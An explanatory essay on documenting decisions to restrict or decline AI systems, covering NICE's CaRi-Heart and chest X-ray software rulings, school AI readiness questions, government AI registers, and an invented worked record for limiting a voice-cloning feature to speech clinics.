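CaRi-Heart is AI software from Caristo Diagnostics, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford. It analyses an ordinary CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. It uses changes in the fat around these arteries to estimate how inflamed the arteries are, which doctors can't tell from the scan alone. It then combines this estimate with other risk factors to predict the patient's risk of dying from heart disease.

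In March 2023 NICE decided that the NHS should use CaRi-Heart only in research. A better prediction helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. NICE's *Recommendations* for the software explain that it might identify people at risk more accurately, but that there was no clear strategy for treating the coronary inflammation it measures.

The main study, of 3,912 people in Germany, showed that CaRi-Heart predicted risk better than a model based on traditional risk factors. But British doctors don't use that model, so it was the wrong comparison. The company had also not set a price for the NHS, and NICE thought introducing the software while researchers collected the evidence could be expensive.

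NICE reopened the case in November 2025. Its *Review decision* (2025) compares the new evidence with each of the four gaps from 2023.

| What NICE lacked in 2023 | What it had in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in UK patients, especially women, people from different ethnic backgrounds and people with no visible disease | A study of 3,393 UK patients in which the software predicted cardiac deaths but seemed to overestimate the risk for people with obstructed arteries; results by demographic group were confidential |
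| Effect on doctors' decisions, compared with UK practice | A study of 744 patients in four NHS trusts, in which doctors changed their plans for 45% |
| Effect on patients' health | No direct evidence, only a model |
| Cost to the NHS | An estimated £1,371 to £3,244 per QALY, at £300 to £700 per scan |

In the study of 744 patients, doctors first chose a treatment in the usual way, then saw the CaRi-Heart report and recorded what they would change. They would start a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for 24% of patients and increase the dose for 13%. They would add further drugs for another 8%, but NICE noted that it does not recommend those changes.

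The row on patients' health is the weakest. In 2023 the committee said the ideal study would follow patients long enough to see whether they had fewer heart attacks or deaths. Because such a study might be difficult, the committee agreed to accept "linked evidence", which means joining the results of separate studies. The company combined the treatment changes seen in the 744 patients with the benefit of statins found in earlier trials. Its model predicted 12% fewer cardiac deaths and 11% fewer heart attacks. NICE warned that statins might not work equally well in the groups the software identifies.

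The standard care that CaRi-Heart was compared with had also changed since the refusal. In December 2023 NICE advised doctors to offer statins more widely, and almost 900,000 more people in England received a statin or a similar drug in 2023–24 than in the previous year. Some patients whom CaRi-Heart would have flagged were now getting the drug anyway, so the software's extra benefit was probably smaller than in the study. Still, the highest cost estimate in the published analyses was £6,592 per QALY, which could rise considerably before reaching NICE's usual limit.

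NICE scheduled two committee meetings for 2026, with a public consultation in between, and published on 2 December as planned. NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use* reports that NICE now recommends CaRi-Heart for everyone who has a CT scan of the heart after chest pain. The centre helped to fund the research, so it is not a neutral source on the software, but its figures from an NHS pilot fit the earlier study. Around half of the pilot's more than 1,600 participants started a statin or moved to a higher dose.

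The restriction lasted more than three and a half years. If the company's model is right, people died because of the wait, since about 300,000 people in England have this scan every year. But the refusal left the company a realistic way to get the decision changed. Doctors had already seen the 744 patients by the time NICE decided, and the committee expected that study to answer one of its questions. The company also knew that linked evidence would be enough, so it did not have to wait years for a trial measuring deaths.

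NICE also explained the refusal to patients in a few sentences. Its *Information for the public* said that the NHS should not routinely use the software, and described what the software does and what researchers still had to find out.

### When new evidence supports the refusal

In September 2023 NICE restricted software that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer to research use, and that restriction is still in force. NICE's *Recommendations* let centres already using the software continue, but only alongside a clinician's review and as part of a proper evaluation. This is a sensible way to treat existing users, because their use then produces evidence.

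*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could look at them first. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients were not diagnosed or treated any sooner, and their cancers were at a similar stage at diagnosis.

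NICE says it will review this guidance if there is new evidence that is "likely to change the recommendations". The trial's result mostly supports the restriction, although the trial tested only the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, and the software might still help them spot cancers they would have missed. NICE therefore has little reason to review the guidance, and a hospital that reads it may never learn about the trial. Whoever keeps a record of a refusal should add evidence that supports it as well as evidence against it, even if only in a one-line note.

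### A model that works in an organisation that isn't ready

Sometimes the obstacle is the organisation that would use the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. Legara and Jose work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education.

The first system estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team had an early model within two months of starting. Collecting data from more schools then took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system, but the team chose not to roll it out faster.

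The team held the system back because its training data covered too few of the settings where the children live, so it was not known to work for children in the others. Schools also needed somewhere to refer the children it identified and a legal basis for sharing data about their health, neither of which a more accurate model would have provided. Legara and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present this as a case of a ready model in an unready institution.

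The second system analyses how children read aloud to detect early signs of learning difficulties. It replaced an earlier idea that the team had dropped because the data it needed did not exist. Before allowing more than a limited pilot, internal reviewers required restrictions on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and precautions against stigmatising labels. They also wanted a plan for keeping the project going if its leaders changed.

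From these cases, Legara and colleagues derive five questions for an organisation that is considering a particular system:

- Do its approval procedures, staff training and daily work have room for the system?
- Can it get suitable data about the people the system will assess?
- Does it have qualified people who can check the results, overrule them and act on them?
- Can it pay for maintenance after the pilot?
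- Has it settled the legal questions, such as consent?

The answers place the system at one of four stages: not ready, internal validation, limited pilot or broader deployment. They aren't added up into a score. One missing item may block the system altogether, while another may only limit it to a pilot or call for closer monitoring. For example, unresolved doubts about whether data sharing is legal may rule out any use, but a shortage of trained operators may still allow a small pilot.

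These five questions are useful for writing reopening conditions. If a school has nobody to help the children a system identifies, the condition for reopening the decision is that the school has someone in that role, and a new version from the supplier wouldn't meet it. Two cases from one school system can't show that these are the right five questions, and Legara and colleagues don't claim that they do.

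### Public registers of government AI

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use, and these could also record refusals. The US federal inventory of AI uses and the UK's algorithmic transparency records both let an agency mark a system as retired. But they list systems that agencies have, had or are working on, so a proposal that an agency turned down at the start will not normally appear. The word "retired" alone also doesn't show whether the system did harm, cost too much or was replaced by a newer version.

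When NICE removed Red dot from its guidance on chest X-ray software, it explained that the product was no longer available in the UK, so readers could see that NICE had not changed its mind about the evidence. A register could require a one-sentence explanation like this for every retired system and add a category for "considered and declined". Agencies would have to decide how serious a proposal must be before they record it. A reasonable threshold would be that somebody had tested the system or asked for money to buy it.

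### A short record for a small organisation

A small organisation can't write dozens of pages about each tool it turns down, but it can fill in one page. In the invented example below, a housing association has tried a tool that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and use | Repair-ranking tool, version 2.1, for requests that tenants send by email or online form |
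| Decision | Stopped for all staff on 1 March, after a six-week trial |
| What we do instead | Two coordinators rank requests by hand; we do not plan to buy a similar tool |
| Main reason | Limited resources: checking the tool's rankings took five hours a week, and ranking by hand takes four |
| Other reasons | Performance: the tool ranked 6 of 40 urgent requests as routine, and the coordinators made the same mistake with 2 |
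| Harm | Missed urgent repairs: checked. Unfair treatment of tenants who write poor English: not checked |
| Disagreement | One coordinator wanted to keep the tool for online forms, where it made fewer mistakes |
| What would reopen the decision | A new version that misses no more than 2 of 40 urgent requests and needs less than two hours of checking a week |
| Still to do | Get the supplier's confirmation that it has deleted tenants' data |
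| Decided by, and next review | Head of repairs; 1 February next year |

Staff can choose the main reason and the other reasons from the six groups that Chappidi and Singh identified. They must also complete a separate entry on harm, even if they stopped for some other reason. In the example, a manager who hears about a faster version next year will see that nobody has checked whether the tool treats tenants with poor English fairly, and can add that check to the new trial.

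The entry on what happens instead shows whether the organisation has given up the idea or only one product. It also provides the comparator, since six missed repairs out of 40 would look worse if the coordinators missed none than if they missed ten.

The organisation can keep the page with its purchasing files, where the next person who gets a sales call from the supplier is likely to look. A public body should publish it as well. If its contract with the supplier forbids publishing test results, it can leave out the figures and say that the contract is the reason.

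## A model record, filled in

A developer that withholds a feature from thousands of customers needs a fuller record than the housing association's single page. The developer has to estimate harm to people outside the company, take account of rivals and let outsiders check its reasons. Two pages, or 500 to 1,000 words, are usually enough if the test results and calculations go in separate files. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers and strain the staff who maintain them, and they expect public versions to be shorter than internal ones.

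Software engineers already write decision records of this length. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) recommends one or two pages for each important design choice. The record below borrows two of its rules. The decision is a full sentence containing "we will", and the consequences include the bad ones. Under a third rule, from *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a team that changes its decision leaves the old record unedited and links it to a new one. The review date follows WA Government's *ADR Design Guardrails* (2025), which puts one beside the decision date.

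For safety cases, Clymer and colleagues ask developers to define the setting in which a system will operate and for how long, and to repeat the assessment if they extend that period. The estimates below therefore cover only six months. They are separate for each affected group, as in Commey's release memorandum.

### An invented voice-copying feature

The company, feature, staff and test results in this example are invented. The studies and rival products mentioned as background are real.

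The feature, Voice Copy, imitates a speaker from 15 seconds of audio, as OpenAI's Voice Engine does. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using audio from a video recorded for a school project.

Many people lose their speech before they have made a long, clear recording. About 95% of people with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, became unable to speak before they died, according to a US database cited in *Communication Support for People with ALS*. Older methods of copying a voice were demanding for patients. In a study described in *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System*, only 18 of 61 people awaiting removal of the voice box were willing and able to record the 210 to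 1,400 sentences required. In *Banking on My Voice*, a patient with motor neurone disease recalls software that needed 50 phrases and reproduced the patient's speech as it was by then, slow and blurred.

Newer tools need much less audio. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports copying the voices of 26 people with tongue cancer from clips of 10 to 12 seconds. The researchers used open-source software on an offline computer, so scammers have access to similar tools. Recordings from another eight patients were unusable, and the study did not measure whether the copies helped anyone communicate after surgery.

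Commercial services often require proof of consent that these patients can't give. OpenAI has the speaker read a fixed phrase, and Microsoft also requires a recorded statement, according to its *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* reports that xAI has users read a passphrase and then compares the two recordings. Someone who can no longer speak would fail all three checks. The invented company therefore offers its feature to clinics, where a therapist can confirm the patient's identity and consent.

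### The record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted access. From 1 December 2026 we will offer Voice Copy 1.0 only to speech clinics, because (A) scammers could use it to imitate people's relatives, (B) we do not know whether our watermark survives a phone call, and (C) our check that the speaker has agreed is too easy to fool. |
| Excluded | Every customer except clinics that employ a registered speech therapist and have passed our identity check (46 so far). |
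| Still allowed | Clinics may copy their own patients' voices once a therapist has confirmed consent. Anyone may use our 30 preset voices. Inside the company, 25 named staff may copy their own voices for testing, on a system with no phone connection. |
| Decided by, and dissent | Head of safety, 1 December 2026. Two of the 14 people who worked on the feature objected. The product lead wanted to release it to anyone who reads out a consent phrase; our reply is under "Options rejected". A test engineer wanted to exclude clinics too, because a thief could steal a clinic's account. We have limited each clinic to 20 new voices a month. |
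| Comparator | Scammers: the best tool that anyone can use without a consent check. In October, relatives believed its copies in 70 of 200 test calls (35%) and ours in 124 (62%). Patients: a standard synthetic voice, or a copy made before they lost their speech. Other customers: rival services that require a consent phrase. |
| Harms and benefits over six months | Harm avoided: $0.2 million to $5 million of fraud in the United States. Benefit kept: about 900 patients get a copied voice through clinics. Benefit lost: 100 to 400 patients who cannot reach a clinic have to wait, and 20,000 to 50,000 other customers use a rival service or a preset voice. Separately, we lose $2 million to $4 million in revenue. |
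| Main uncertainties | How much fraud a general release would add, since scammers have other tools. Whether software can detect our watermark after a phone call. |
| Options rejected | General release with a consent phrase: copied voices passed our check in 12 of 200 attempts. Blocking only famous people's voices: this would not protect ordinary families. Excluding clinics: about 900 patients would lose out. |
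| Evidence to collect | By 15 May 2027, an outside laboratory tests the watermark on 2,000 copied clips and 2,000 genuine recordings, our safety team repeats the consent test, and clinics report how many patients still use their copied voice after three months. Budget: $80,000. |
| Reopening conditions | The restriction ends, unless a review finds a new danger, if the laboratory detects the watermark in at least 90% of clips under each of seven kinds of compression, with false alarms on at most 1% of genuine recordings, and at most 1 of 200 copied voices passes the consent check. We will review the decision within 14 days if a rival offers everyone, without a consent check, copies that relatives believe in at least 55% of test calls. We will review it within two days if anyone commits fraud through a clinic's account. |
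| Publication | Public: this record. Auditors: recordings and full test results. Sealed: the method that fooled our consent check. |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, by the head of safety. If we miss it, the restriction continues and we publish a notice that the review is overdue. |

### Where the figures come from

The fraud estimate starts from a real figure. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that Americans lost more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress scams", in which a caller uses a copied voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The company assumes the true total is 4 to 20 times higher because many victims never report the crime. That gives losses of $10 million to $50 million over six months. To get the range in the record, the company assumes a general release would add 2% to 10% to those losses.

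The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams of every kind in 2025 (FTC, 2026). A 2% to 10% increase on half of that sum would be $35 million to $175 million. But the total includes scams that a voice-copying tool would not help, such as fake text messages about unpaid road tolls.

The company can weigh the benefit of the restriction against the delay by dividing the harm avoided by the number of patients who have to wait. The result ranges from $500 of fraud prevented per waiting patient ($0.2 million ÷ 400) to $50,000 ($5 million ÷ 100). Many readers would accept the restriction at $50,000 and reject it at $500. The calculation leaves out the other customers and the distress that scams cause, but the company can use it to decide which estimates to narrow first.

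The condition on the watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect, needs exact wording because compression can destroy the signal. In *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), software detected one watermark in 93% of clean clips but in 1% after compression to AAC, a common audio format. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) tested watermarks against AI-based compression, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed watermarks and false alarms. Five existing methods scored at most 0.252, and their own method scored between 0.826 and 0.987.

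A developer could therefore make the same watermark pass or fail by choosing which compression to test it with. The invented company commits to testing the watermark under the seven conditions that *RVCBench* (2026) used to test the quality of copied speech: MP3, AAC and Opus, each at two quality settings, and a simulated phone line.

It also has to specify the recordings used to measure false alarms. One detector in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) flagged 0.7% of one model's unwatermarked speech but 4.3% of genuine human recordings. A bank that took 10,000 calls a day and relied on the first figure would expect to flag 70 innocent callers a day but would flag 430.

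The company's condition covers only what happens to audio in ordinary use. Passing this test would still be useful to know about, because many scammers won't try to remove a watermark, but it would not show that the watermark can withstand a determined expert. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025) found that none of the methods it examined withstood every distortion tested.

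### The review six months later

On 14 May 2027 the laboratory delivers its results. On 20 May a rival releases a voice-copying feature that anyone can use without a consent check. The company tests the rival's feature and holds its review on the planned date of 1 June, which also meets the 14-day deadline. It leaves the December record unchanged and links it to this entry:

| Reason in December | New evidence | Does the reason still apply? |
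|---|---|---|
| A. Scammers could imitate relatives | Relatives believed the rival's copies in 116 of 200 test calls (58%), so scammers have a close substitute. | Less strongly. We now expect a general release to add $25,000 to $750,000 of fraud over three months. |
| B. The watermark may not survive a phone call | The laboratory detected it in 95% to 99% of clips under six kinds of compression, but in 71% on the simulated phone line. False alarms: 12 of 2,000 (0.6%). | Yes. |
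| C. The consent check is too easy to fool | Copied voices passed in 5 of 200 attempts, down from 12. | Yes. The limit is 1. |

> **Decision, 1 June 2027.** We will keep access restricted and review it again on 1 September. Clinics report that 310 of 420 patients still use their copied voice after three months, so from 15 June they will also offer video appointments. With these and the rival's feature, we expect 10 to 50 patients to be waiting over the next three months. By 15 August, the laboratory will repeat the phone-line test and our safety team will repeat the consent test. The product lead objects that scammers can use the rival's feature instead.

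The December record required a detection rate of at least 90% in each of the seven conditions, and the watermark fell short on the phone line, where the scams take place. The average across the conditions was 93%, so a developer that had written only "at least 90%", without "each", could have announced a pass.

The product lead has a good point, because the rival's release greatly reduces the harm that the restriction prevents. If 50 to 200 patients still had to wait, the company would be preventing only $125 to $15,000 of fraud for each. If 10 to 50 had to wait, the range would be $500 to $75,000, close to what the company accepted in December. The case for continuing the restriction therefore depends heavily on the video appointments. If few clinics offer them, the company should bring the next review forward.

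### Does the paperwork discourage refusals?

A busy team may choose to release a feature if holding it back requires a two-page record and releasing it requires no writing. This is unlikely for a new frontier model, because the system card and the reports required by law are much longer than two pages. The objection is stronger for a single feature like Voice Copy, which a company might launch with a short announcement.

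Ordering staff to write more records won't solve the problem. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. It found that organisations often gave staff too few resources and too little reason to document AI systems.

The best answer to this objection is to require the same template for releases. If the company released Voice Copy, it would then have to record the expected harm, the dissent and the conditions for withdrawal, so releasing it would take as much writing as refusing to.

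Writing the record also shouldn't hold up a restriction. On the first day, the decision-maker can fill in four fields: the decision, who is excluded, who decided and the next review date. The other fields can follow within 14 days, and a delay in deployment that ends before then needs only the first four. The UK government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* takes a similar approach to approval, letting teams make their own decisions and escalate those with a wider impact.

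The person who proposes the restriction shouldn't have to write the whole record. Amironesei and Dunietz advise against making one person responsible for documentation. The product team can better estimate the benefit lost, and the safety team can better estimate the harm avoided. In the invented case, two days of writing would cost far less than the $80,000 of tests. The company would also need those tests before a responsible release.

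### Faults an assessor can spot quickly

An assessor can check a two-page record for these faults in a few minutes, before reading any of the test results.

| Fault | Quick check |
|---|---|
| No end condition | Look for a result or event that would end the restriction. "When it is safe" doesn't count. |
| No benefit side | Look for the number of people who go without the feature and what they use instead. |
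| Evidence that postdates the decision | Compare the date of each test with the date of the decision. Later evidence belongs in a review entry. |
| A category that doesn't match actual access | Try to sign up as an ordinary customer. Ask whether staff or unlisted partners use the feature. |
| A missing milder option | See how rivals restrict the same feature, and whether the record explains why that wouldn't be enough. |
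| A pass mark that can hide a failure | Check whether it applies to an average or to each condition, and what counts as a false alarm. |
| Evidence that nobody has to collect | Look for a name, a deadline and a budget. |
| Edited reasons | Compare the record with an archived copy from the day of the decision. |

The third fault is easy to commit without meaning to deceive anyone. Winecoff and Bogen point out that facts about how a team developed a system can be very hard to reconstruct later. Staff who write the record months afterwards may misremember a test as the reason for a decision made before the test was run.

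Real restrictions on voice copying show the first two faults. In a product announcement, OpenAI says it limits custom voices to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology". That sentence includes no end condition or estimate of who goes without. OpenAI's 2024 post on Voice Engine was better because it described patients who benefited and set conditions for a wide release, including speakers' consent and a list of forbidden voices. The consent phrase now meets the first of these conditions, but OpenAI's current guide to custom voices doesn't mention the list.

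xAI's *Custom Voices* limits the feature to the United States, except Illinois. An outsider can easily apply that rule, but the page doesn't explain whether the reason is safety, local law or something else.
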